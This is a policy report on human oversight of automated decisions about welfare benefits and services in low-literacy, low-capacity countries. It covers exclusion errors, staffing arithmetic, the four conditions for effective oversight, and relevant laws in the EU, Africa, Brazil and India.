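# Human Oversight of AI Decisions on Rights and Services Where Digital Literacy and Institutional Capacity Are Low

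## Automated public decisions where officials, connections and skills are scarce

Governments use software to help decide who gets food rations, cash grants, health cover or an early court date. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an official makes based on the software's output. Human oversight means that people monitor such a system, judge its outputs and can change or stop them. A reviewer is the person who checks an output, such as a clerk, a judge or a member of an appeal panel. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output. Laws and statements of AI principles rely on human oversight to catch mistakes. They rely on it most in countries where it is hardest to provide, because oversight requires a reviewer with time and skill, and usually also someone who complains, but public offices there have few staff and citizens are often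 offline.

For example, a widow in a rural district applies for a monthly food subsidy. She cannot use the online form, so a clerk at a village kiosk fills it in from her papers. The clerk could notice that two of them spell the family name differently. That evening the software checks her details against a register of salaried employees, matches her to a different woman with the same name and birth year who works in the city, and refuses the application. An official at the district office approves the day's list of four hundred decisions. He could open her file first, but nothing on the list sets it apart. Her son's phone receives a text message with a reason code, in a language she does not read. Some weeks later the owner of the ration shop tells her that her name is missing. He could also tell her where to complain if he knew. She pays for the bus to the district office, where a desk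 officer sees the same refusal on a screen and may or may not have the authority to correct it. An appeal panel could ask for proof of what she earns. A ministry official who read a year of such appeals could notice that women with common surnames keep losing their rations, and change the matching rule.

Six people could have put this right. Three of them get the chance only if she finds out, travels and objects.

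### What the software does, and how it goes wrong

The simplest systems apply fixed eligibility rules, such as paying a pension to anyone over sixty who has no other pension. This software does exactly what it was programmed to do, so its errors come from bad rules or bad inputs. For example, if half of a district's older people have no birth certificate and a registrar guessed their ages, the software will reject every sixty-three-year-old whose age was recorded as sixty or less.

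Other systems look for the same person in different databases, such as grant applications and the tax register. The software compares identity numbers where both databases hold them, and otherwise names, birth dates and addresses, with a threshold for how similar two entries must be. A loose threshold can attribute a stranger's salary to an applicant, while a strict one can miss people whose names two clerks spelled differently. Even a correct match can mislead if the other database still lists a job that ended last year. South Africa screens applicants for its relief grant by matching records, and the Indian state of Telangana has cancelled food cards based on such matches.

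A proxy means test is a model that estimates a household's income or consumption from traits such as roof material and assets. Governments turn to it where most people work informally and there are no payslips to inspect. Statisticians first survey a sample of households in detail, recording what each one eats, buys and grows. They then fit an equation, typically a linear regression:

log(consumption) = b₀ + b₁ × (tin roof) + b₂ × (rooms per person) + b₃ × (owns a motorcycle) + … + error

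The programme asks every applicant the short list of questions, applies the fitted weights b to the answers, and accepts households whose estimate falls below a cut-off. Kenya uses this kind of model to set health premiums.

The equation in a proxy means test assigns each household the typical consumption of households with the same traits, even if the family is much poorer than its roof suggests. Estimates therefore bunch towards the middle, and the very poorest tend to look better off than they are. Traits also change slowly. A man who loses his job in March still owns his motorcycle in April. The test can therefore refuse a destitute household even when every answer on the form is true, and the refusal is hard to appeal because the file may contain no mistake to point to.

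The newest tools are language-model assistants, which generate text. Officials use them to summarise case files, draft decisions or answer the public's questions. Their errors typically appear in the same fluent, confident prose as the rest of the text. For example, a summary can omit the one document that mattered, or a draft can cite a rule that does not exist. Two people who ask the same question in different words may also get different answers.

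Much of what governments call artificial intelligence belongs to the first three groups, and a clerk could work through a good deal of it by hand. This makes oversight easier in one respect, because an official can read a rule or a list of weights in a way that he cannot read a language model. But the widow's reviewer mainly needs to know whether she has a salary, not how the software reached its answer. To find out, he needs evidence from outside the system, time to look at it and the authority to act on it, whether the output came from a neural network or a spreadsheet. A law that required human oversight only for machine learning would miss most of the refusals in question.

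### Exclusion and inclusion errors

A programme makes an exclusion error when it refuses or removes an eligible person, and an inclusion error when it accepts an ineligible one. Consider a hypothetical district of 1,000 households, where the law entitles the poorest 200 to a grant and the budget covers exactly 200 grants.

| | Programme accepts | Programme refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 120 | 80 (exclusion errors) | 200 |
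| Not eligible | 80 (inclusion errors) | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The programme has handled 840 of 1,000 households correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 84 per cent accuracy. But it has wrongly refused 80 of the 200 eligible households, or 40 per cent, and software that refused everybody would be 80 per cent accurate. Inclusion error also depends on the denominator. The 80 households accepted in error are 40 per cent of those accepted but only 10 per cent of those that should have been refused, and a ministry can quote whichever figure suits it. The two errors are equal in number here because there are only 200 grants for 200 eligible households, so every ineligible household accepted takes an eligible one's place. With money for 300 grants, the programme could accept less certain cases and reach more of the 200, but it would also accept more ineligible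 households.

Officials can detect inclusion errors more easily than exclusion errors. Auditors can trace payments made to ineligible people, but an audit that samples only people on the payment list will miss households that were wrongly excluded, received nothing and had their files closed.

To find the 80 incorrect refusals without waiting for complaints, reviewers would have to check all 800 refusals, nine in ten of which are correct. At twenty minutes a file, this would take one official about 33 working days. In a district of 100,000 households with the same proportions, it would take about fifteen officials a full year, and many district offices have fewer than fifteen officials in total.

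Both kinds of error do harm. Money paid to the wrong household could have gone to another, and a programme known for paying the comfortable loses public support. But the harm from an exclusion error depends heavily on who suffers it. Economists often treat wellbeing as rising with the logarithm of income, a convenient approximation that reflects how the same sum matters more to someone who has less. If two households living on 100 and 1,000 a month are each wrongly denied a benefit of 30 a month, the poorer one loses nearly nine times as much wellbeing by this measure.

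That is probably still too low. The richer household covers the gap from savings. The poorer one borrows at a high rate, sells a goat or takes a child out of school, and a back payment six months later does not undo any of this. The poorer household has more reason to appeal but is less able to afford it. If the trip to the district office costs 5 in fares and lost wages, that is a twentieth of its monthly income and a two-hundredth of the richer household's.

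### How scarce the connections and skills are

Digital literacy is the ability to find, understand and use information and services through digital devices. It requires a device and a connection, and the standard estimates of access to both come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, are online and 2 billion are offline. Internet use is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries. It is also lower in rural areas (63 per cent) than in cities (82 per cent), and lower among women (74 per cent) than among men (79 per cent).

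Lack of network coverage explains little of why people are offline. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so about a fifth of humanity has a signal but does not use the internet. Price is part of the reason. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1 per cent of average national income per person, about three times the accepted target of 2 per cent. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a phone, so a government that notifies people by text message will often be sending the message to a relative's phone.

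Skills are scarcer than connections. According to *Competency*, a chapter of the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, fewer than 5 per cent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, against 21 per cent in lower-middle-income, 38 per cent in upper-middle-income and 66 per cent in high-income countries. The data are for 2023 and include only five low-income countries, so the figure for that group is rough. Basic skills here mean simple smartphone use, social media and digital payments. *Competency* classes the use of online government services as an intermediate skill, and fewer than 15 per cent of people in lower-middle-income countries have intermediate skills. Designers of an online appeal form for such a country should probably start from that figure, not from the share of people with a phone.

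ITU's *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025) describes a method that measures skills by what people have done online rather than how able they feel. Surveys ask about their activities over the last three months in five areas: communication, problem solving, safety, content creation, and handling information. A person has basic skills overall after doing at least one activity in every area. Only eight countries have reported that overall measure, and the share of their internet users with basic skills ranges from 16 to 74 per cent. Skills are generally weak except in communication, where at least three-quarters of internet users have basic skills in every country with data. But someone who sends voice messages all day may be unable to upload a scanned document to a portal. ITU (2025) also finds large gaps between the most and least educated in problem solving and content creation,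 and low safety skills among people with little education, which leaves them more exposed to scams.

Low literacy also makes automated decisions harder to understand. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. Adult literacy stood at 88 per cent worldwide. Light of Truth's *International Literacy Day* (2025), citing a UNESCO fact sheet, gives rates of 77 per cent in Central and Southern Asia and 69 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) explains that the test is whether a person can read and write a simple sentence about daily life, and that passing it does not show that she can fill in a job application or follow written health instructions. A refusal notice that cites a regulation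 and a deadline is harder to read than either, so these rates overstate how many people could understand one.

Governments can ease or worsen these problems through their decisions about staffed service counters. South Centre's *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2026), a submission from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns that replacing staffed services with automated portals can exclude vulnerable groups, and that avoiding this requires a stable connection, working hardware and enough digital literacy. People without these often got their mistakes fixed at a staffed counter.

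### How scarce the officials are

Institutional capacity is the staff, skills, money, records and legal authority that a public body has for its tasks. It is harder to measure than internet use, but figures exist for some of its components. According to the World Bank, low-income countries have less than 1 per cent of the world's information technology specialists, and fewer than one in a hundred of their people have advanced digital skills. Middle-income countries train many more skilled people, but many of them leave. In India, Pakistan and South Africa, two to three skilled people left each country for every one who arrived, based on LinkedIn data for 2022.

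Capacity also affects whether governments implement the rules they adopt. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed AI governance in 135 countries with data up to September 2025. They found evidence of implementation for 55 per cent of the frameworks in force, and for 45 per cent of those in the Global South. Only 28 countries had built independent oversight bodies. The index covers national arrangements, not district offices, so it does not measure how many minutes an official has for each file, which is what the person affected most depends on.

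Robert Opp and Vilas Dhar, who wrote the index's two forewords, both cite weak bargaining power as a cause of low implementation but disagree about capacity. Opp, of the UN Development Programme, attributes low implementation to structural conditions, including finance, infrastructure, bargaining power, the ability to evaluate technology and how much work institutions can take on. Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic funder, thinks the problem is bargaining power rather than capacity. He argues that these countries can write good rules but must regulate technology that they depend on and cannot replace. Capacity and bargaining power are harder to separate than Dhar suggests. South Centre describes how authority can drift from public institutions to foreign vendors when core administrative work runs on proprietary systems. If an office has no programmer of its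 own and its contract lets only the supplier make changes, it lacks capacity because it lacked bargaining power. A reviewer there may know that the matching rule is wrong but be unable to change it.

### Why the two shortages compound

Where oversight relies on complaints, the number of wrong refusals that somebody corrects is roughly a product:

corrected errors = exclusion errors × share who complain × share of complaints that reviewers resolve correctly

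If half of the 80 wrongly refused households complain and reviewers decide nine in ten of those cases correctly, 36 households recover their grant. If one in ten complains and reviewers decide half of the cases correctly, 4 do. Better reviewers alone would raise the 4 to about 7, and more complaints alone would raise it to 20. Low digital literacy reduces the share of households that complain, and low institutional capacity reduces the share of complaints decided correctly. Because these shares multiply, a government that improves only one will see disappointing results and may conclude that the improvement did not work.

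The shares also affect each other. When neighbours report that the trip to the office was wasted, fewer people go. A minister who sees eight complaints from a thousand households thinks the system is working well, so the ministry does not hire reviewers. In such a place, a low complaint rate is very weak evidence that the software is accurate.

Rich countries also have pockets where skills are scarce. By the World Bank's figures, 66 per cent of people in high-income countries have basic digital skills, so about a third do not. allAfrica (2025), reporting on a World Bank publication, puts the share of adults in European Union countries who struggle with digital tasks at nearly half. ProLiteracy (2025), which campaigns for adult education, counts 59 million adults in the United States who read at or below the lowest levels. Skilled staff are also scarce, since only about one person in ten in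 high-income countries has advanced digital skills, and a small-town benefits office has to compete with banks to hire them. The shortage of skills may also be harder to see in rich countries because many have scaled back regular tracking of literacy, according to Our World in Data.

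## What makes human oversight meaningful

The district official who approved the widow's refusal had 400 decisions on his list that day, which left at most 72 seconds for each over eight hours. He could see the system's outputs and open her file, so an inspector with a checklist would probably have recorded that human oversight was in place, even though the refusal would have gone out unchanged without him.

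Human oversight is meaningful when it can correct wrong decisions and actually does. An inspector can check in advance whether a reviewer is able to correct them by looking closely at the reviewer's job. Establishing that wrong decisions are actually corrected requires evidence about outcomes, and an arrangement that looks sound on paper may still leave them uncorrected.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, work out what the "can" part requires. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

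- Causal power: the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an override that the office ignores by default. The paper calls these "pseudo-options".
- Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would follow from stepping in. She may be unsure about some of it.
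- Self-control: the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. An exhausted person may fail this condition, and so may anyone whose job is so dull that a normal mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and gives suitable weight to the other interests involved.

On this account, a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so calling a reviewer effective means she is effective enough for her setting. Unfortunately, they don't say how much is enough, which is what an office with three reviewers most needs to know.

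The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, built on this list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It made one important change, replacing Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control with agency, which means that the reviewer must be able to override the system when appropriate without fear of what her employer will do. Self-control concerns the reviewer's state of mind, while agency concerns her position in the office, and she can have either without the other. For example, a well-rested clerk still lacks agency if her manager punishes overrides. The condition is best read as requiring both, so that the reviewer is in a fit state to judge and free to act on her judgment.

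### Removing one condition at a time

Failures of oversight usually involve several missing conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the category. But according to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Fixing any one of these problems would probably have changed little, so the Polish case cannot show which condition mattered.

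A cleaner test is to suppose that the reviewer of the widow's file has time, information, freedom and goodwill, and then to remove these one at a time.

An official without causal power, the power to change a decision, can open a refused applicant's file and see that the salary in it belongs to a different woman, but can only add a comment, not reverse the refusal. Advisers to England's exams regulator, Ofqual, were in a similar position in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades from each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, so more expertise would not have helped.

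Suppose instead that he can reverse the refusal but his screen shows only "income above threshold", without the employer's name or the address on the matched record. He now lacks epistemic access, because whether he reverses every such refusal or none of them, he isn't judging her case. Officials can also lack the training to use the information they have. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers had the legal authority to disregard a score, but EDPS reports that they often did not know how to interpret the scores, so they could not tell when to disregard one.

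Self-control is easiest to lose late in the day. An official may have the right record on the screen and be able to act on it, but the applicant's file is his 380th and he has stopped reading. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, who could have braked, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators also faulted Uber, whose system did too little to keep the driver watching the road or to notice when she was not. When oversight depends on someone staying alert through hours in which nothing happens, the employer is partly responsible for keeping that person alert.

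Finally, a caseworker may have everything else he needs for oversight but little reason to care about the claimant, for example if his office ranks staff by files closed and reopening her file would take twenty minutes. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. According to EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to stop a bad notice, but managers set volume targets and many staff processed notices without proper review. This account is a little too simple, since the calculation behind the notices was itself wrong and no caseworker could change it. But the effect of the targets is plausible, and experimental evidence points the same way. EDPS describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the European Commission's research service, in which participants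 tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had spelled those interests out.

Overseers' intentions therefore depend partly on the office they work in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, argues that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflict when one person both uses the system to make decisions and checks it for unfairness. A district office with four staff may be unable to separate the two jobs.

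### Agreement rates are poor evidence

Override counts are hard to interpret, although offices often use them as evidence that their reviewers correct errors. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right.

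Meaningful oversight requires reviewers to correct a high share of the software's wrong outputs and overturn a low share of its right ones. A ministry cannot show this by publishing only its override rate. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100. A reviewer who finds and reverses all five errors has the same 5% override rate as one who reverses five decisions at random, but the second reviewer has most likely corrected no errors and wronged five people. To tell the two apart, someone has to establish the right answer independently for a sample of cases, then calculate both shares.

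### Neighbouring ideas

"Human in the loop" describes a person's position in a process that cannot finish without some human act, such as a click or a signature. An official with 400 decisions to approve is in the loop, while a ministry official who reads a year of appeals is not, though she may correct far more errors. A promise of a human in the loop in a procurement document therefore guarantees very little.

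Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gave it an influential definition with two conditions. Under "tracking", the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. Under "tracing", an outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to review individual cases. A pension rule that pays everyone over sixty could satisfy both, provided that the ages on file are right and an accountable official understood the rule when adopting it. A proxy means test fails tracking because it cannot respond to a good reason for help,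 such as a lost job. Control in this sense is a property of the whole arrangement, while oversight is work that somebody does within it, and good oversight can supply some of the control the software lacks.

Appeal, audit and consultation overlap with oversight in different ways. An appeal is a form of oversight that starts only when the affected person objects. An audit examines a batch of decisions or the whole system, and auditors typically report what they find but cannot change it. An audit becomes part of oversight when somebody with authority has to act on the report. A consultation collects opinions, often before the system exists. The people consulted may know how names are spelled in their district, but they usually have no power over what the ministry does with that knowledge.

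The EDPS analyses only real-time oversight, because a person can then still step in before the output takes effect. That limit makes sense for a car, but correcting a monthly ration in the third week, though much worse than correcting it on the first day, is still much better than not correcting it at all. Sterz and colleagues also count reversing faulty decisions as oversight, which suits public benefits better.

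### Correcting a case and correcting a system

Robodebt shows why it matters what a reviewer can change. The scheme took the tax office's figure for a person's yearly income and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of $26,000 would average $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income, and calculate that she owed money.

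A caseworker with the seasonal worker's payslips could cancel her false debt, which would correct her case. The software would keep producing the same kind of false debt for other seasonal workers until someone corrected the system by removing the averaging rule. Even then, people who had already paid would not get refunds unless officials reopened their cases.

Different people usually hold these powers, and sometimes only the supplier can change the rule. An office can therefore repeat the same error for years even if its reviewers are attentive and meet all four conditions for individual cases. When a ministry describes its system as "overseen", a useful question is which of these powers its reviewers have.

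### How many minutes a case gets

The staffing a review needs is simple to calculate, and the result is often discouraging. Suppose, for illustration, that software flags 10,000 cases a month and a proper review takes 15 minutes, enough to open the file, compare two records and perhaps make a phone call. Reviewing every flagged case would then take 2,500 hours of staff time a month.

10,000 cases × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours a month

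A full-time official works about 160 hours a month, so the office needs about 16 reviewers. If it has three, they have 480 hours between them:

480 hours × 60 ÷ 10,000 cases = 2.9 minutes a case

Each of the three reviewers would clear about 167 files a day, assuming nobody takes leave, attends training or deals with visitors. If each person more realistically spends 120 hours a month on review, the office needs 21 people. Three people would have a little over two minutes per case.

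When a reviewer has less than three minutes per file, the conditions start to fail together. Time pressure reduces epistemic access because the reviewer cannot look for evidence outside the system. Exhaustion weakens self-control. The reviewer may formally keep causal power, but if an override requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, each override puts them three files behind.

The office could insist on 15 minutes per case. Three reviewers would then complete 1,920 cases a month and leave 8,080 waiting. After a year the backlog would be about 97,000 cases, or more than four years of work. If payments stop while a case waits, the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

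Another option is to review a sample of decisions. EDPS accepts this for high-volume programmes but lists serious drawbacks: reviewers find harm only after it has happened, and people outside the sample may never learn that the decision about them was wrong. It recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and a procedure for turning findings into changes to the system.

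Whether it is better to review a sample of flags carefully or to skim them all depends on what the office does with the findings. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 flags are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong flags they see when they spend 15 minutes on each flag, but only 20 per cent when they spend three minutes.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
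| 16 reviewers, 15 minutes each case | 10,000 | 800 |
| 3 reviewers, about 3 minutes each case | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 reviewers, 15 minutes each, random sample | 1,920 | about 154 |

By this count, skimming every file works better than reading a fifth of them carefully. But careful reviewers also learn why the errors happened. If they notice that 60 per cent of the errors come from one loose matching rule, and somebody has the authority to tighten it and re-run the month's cases, that change could correct about 600 decisions. Three reviewers and a programmer would then do nearly as well as sixteen reviewers.

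This works only when the errors share a cause and the office can get its software changed. The misses of a proxy means test often have no common cause. Otherwise, the office can only add reviewers or flag fewer cases. Digital Government Hub's *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to overseeing AI in public benefits, lists adequate resourcing among its best practices, which in the example means paying thirteen more salaries.

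### European law on human review

Whether a three-minute review is legal depends on the country, and in most of the texts below the answer is uncomfortably close to yes.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the model for many other laws. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The right does not apply if the person gives explicit consent, a contract requires the processing, or a law authorises it. Where the exception is consent or contract, *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject* of the regulation still guarantees people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

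That list does not automatically apply when a law authorises the decision, as is normal for a benefits agency. The authorising law must instead contain its own "suitable measures". The GDPR's preamble recommends human intervention in every case, but the preamble is not legally binding.

The word "solely" creates a second gap. If a clerk signs each refusal, the agency can argue that a human decided and that Article 22 does not apply. European regulators tried to close this gap in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the guidelines' test, which says that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant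 data. If someone asks for human intervention after the decision, the guidelines require a thorough assessment. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* notes that this assessment includes any additional information the person supplies.

A three-minute review would probably fail that test for a file like the widow's, which holds several documents and a disputed match, but it might pass for a file with two fields. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the EU's Court of Justice was similarly sceptical of nominal human decisions in the 2023 SCHUFA case. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

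Article 22 may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, proposed turning it from a right into a list of circumstances that permit automated decisions, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but they must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

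The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Annex III of the act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. The rules for systems on that list do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives their start date as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and most of the others were still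 in development.

Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a near-final version, found Article 14 a loose collection of requirements at very different levels of detail. They point out that it requires that reviewers can interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. This omission matters a great deal for welfare programmes, where errors such as a stranger's salary in the widow's file are in the input. The act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, and its preamble excludes systems that follow rules written solely by people, so many eligibility rules and simple database matches would probably fall outside it.

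An office could give reviewers three minutes a case even if its system complies with Article 14, because that article concerns what the product makes possible. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A court could interpret "support" to include enough time, but the same article leaves users free to organise their own resources, and neither article sets a general minimum for time or staffing. Legislators could have set one, as they did for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For that use, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

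The effect of oversight rules will depend heavily on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. The three-reviewer office would pass a checklist because it has trained staff, an override button and a manual. It would be much less likely to pass if an inspector inserted fifty known errors into the month's cases and counted how many the reviewers corrected.

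### Laws and principles elsewhere

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that have legal consequences or substantial effects and rest solely on automated processing "intended to provide a profile" of a person. A database match that looks up whether an applicant has an income may not count as a profile. The section exempts decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate protective measures. For some contract decisions, it requires that the person get a chance to make representations and enough information about the system's logic to do so. It sets no standard for how carefully anyone must read the representations, so a three-minute review would satisfy the wording. Such a review might also take the decision outside the section, because the decision would no longer be solely automated.

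Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act largely follows the GDPR but adds a duty to tell people in writing when a solely automated decision has been made about them. They can then ask the organisation to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. The organisation must consider what they send, and report the steps it took and the outcome. A reviewer could do all this in three minutes unless a court interpreted "consider" to require a substantive review. The Act also gives agencies a perverse incentive to add a nominal reviewer to every decision, because they can then claim that they owe nobody the notice.

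As passed in 2018, Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions based solely on automated processing. A provisional measure deleted the words "by a natural person" that December. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. People can still request a review and an explanation of the criteria, but the law does not require a human to carry out the review.

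India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people no right to human review of automated decisions. It does require organisations to offer a way to raise grievances, and to keep personal data complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. The accuracy duty could help someone with a false match if she can find out about the match. The act also lets the central government exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order.

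UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, comes close to meeting the four conditions. It says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision. It also extends oversight beyond individual reviewers to the public. But it is not binding, and a staff member with 10,000 submissions, too many to review properly, would still formally fit its description.

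The African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014, a treaty in force since 2023, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates personal traits. It binds only the states that have ratified it, and it does not define what a human must contribute to a decision. The union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 is a policy document and gives individuals no right to review.

None of these texts sets a minimum review time, a caseload limit or a ratio of reviewers to decisions. A fixed minimum would be too high for trivial cases and too low for hard ones. A workable alternative would be to require agencies to publish the average time per review and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. An applicant's lawyer could then use these figures to argue that a review was a token gesture.

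### When the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent an error can still take the blame for it, which protects the people who could have prevented it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The EDPS quotes her as saying that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. If a newspaper reports the widow's case, the ministry can name the official who approved her refusal.

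Requiring a human reviewer may leave applicants no safer while giving the agency somebody to discipline, which is an objection to human oversight as a policy. The problem is worse where data protection laws restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, because a powerless reviewer can then weaken the applicant's legal protection as well as shield the agency's managers.

The four conditions contain most of an answer. Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the standard conditions for moral responsibility. Hence their formula:

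effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

A ministry cannot infer that the official is responsible for an error just because it made him the overseer. He was an effective overseer only if he knew enough to be responsible. If he had 72 seconds and no view of the matched record, he did not know enough to be responsible for the error, and for the same reason he was not an effective overseer. It is inconsistent to call his review a sham and also blame him for missing the error.

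*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those with one. The experiment measured how people felt about a simulated accident, so it cannot settle who deserves blame. But it suggests a practical risk, because a reviewer who believes her review changes nothing has little reason to read the next file carefully.

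Reviewers should still be accountable, because people who expect to explain their decisions may take more care over them. But the effect depends on which decisions they have to explain. Sterz and colleagues note that if reviewers must file a report after each override, some will let a bad output stand to avoid defending themselves. An office could ask for a short reason whether the reviewer approves or overrides the output, or check a random selection of approvals as closely as it checks overrides.

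The four conditions for meaningful oversight therefore describe what an agency must provide, and the agency should have to show that it has provided them. EDPS proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should presume that the system is deciding on its own. If the law adopted that presumption, the refusal the widow received would count as an automated decision even though an official approved it, and she would keep whatever rights she has against such decisions. Responsibility would rest with those who had the power, the knowledge and the freedom to prevent the error. In the office with three reviewers and 10,000 cases, that probably means whoever approved the budget after seeing how many cases each reviewer would have to handle.

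## Whether a reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one

Even if the ministry approves the budget and every file gets fifteen minutes, the reviewers still have to notice which refusals are wrong. On the screen, a match to a stranger's salary looks the same as a match to the applicant's own. Researchers have measured how well people spot such errors, but they have mostly studied doctors, students and human resources staff rather than welfare officials.

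### Hits and false alarms

Checking decisions is a detection task, like looking for tumours on scans. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs they overturn, and their false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs they overturn.

Signal detection theory combines the two into a single measure of skill, called sensitivity or d'. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work:

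d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who overturns the same share of right outputs as of wrong ones has a d' of 0, however many he overturns. One who overturns 93 per cent of the wrong outputs and 7 per cent of the right ones has a d' of about 3.

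If 800 of 10,000 refusals are wrong, a reviewer who overturns 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones would reverse 240 wrong refusals and 460 right ones.

| | Overturned | Left standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Right refusals | 460 | 8,740 | 9,200 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

d' = z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 1.1

This reviewer is six times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. Even so, he leaves 560 eligible households without their benefit and grants it to 460 that do not qualify. If both kinds of mistake count equally, his review makes the results worse, raising the total from the software's 800 mistakes to 1,020.

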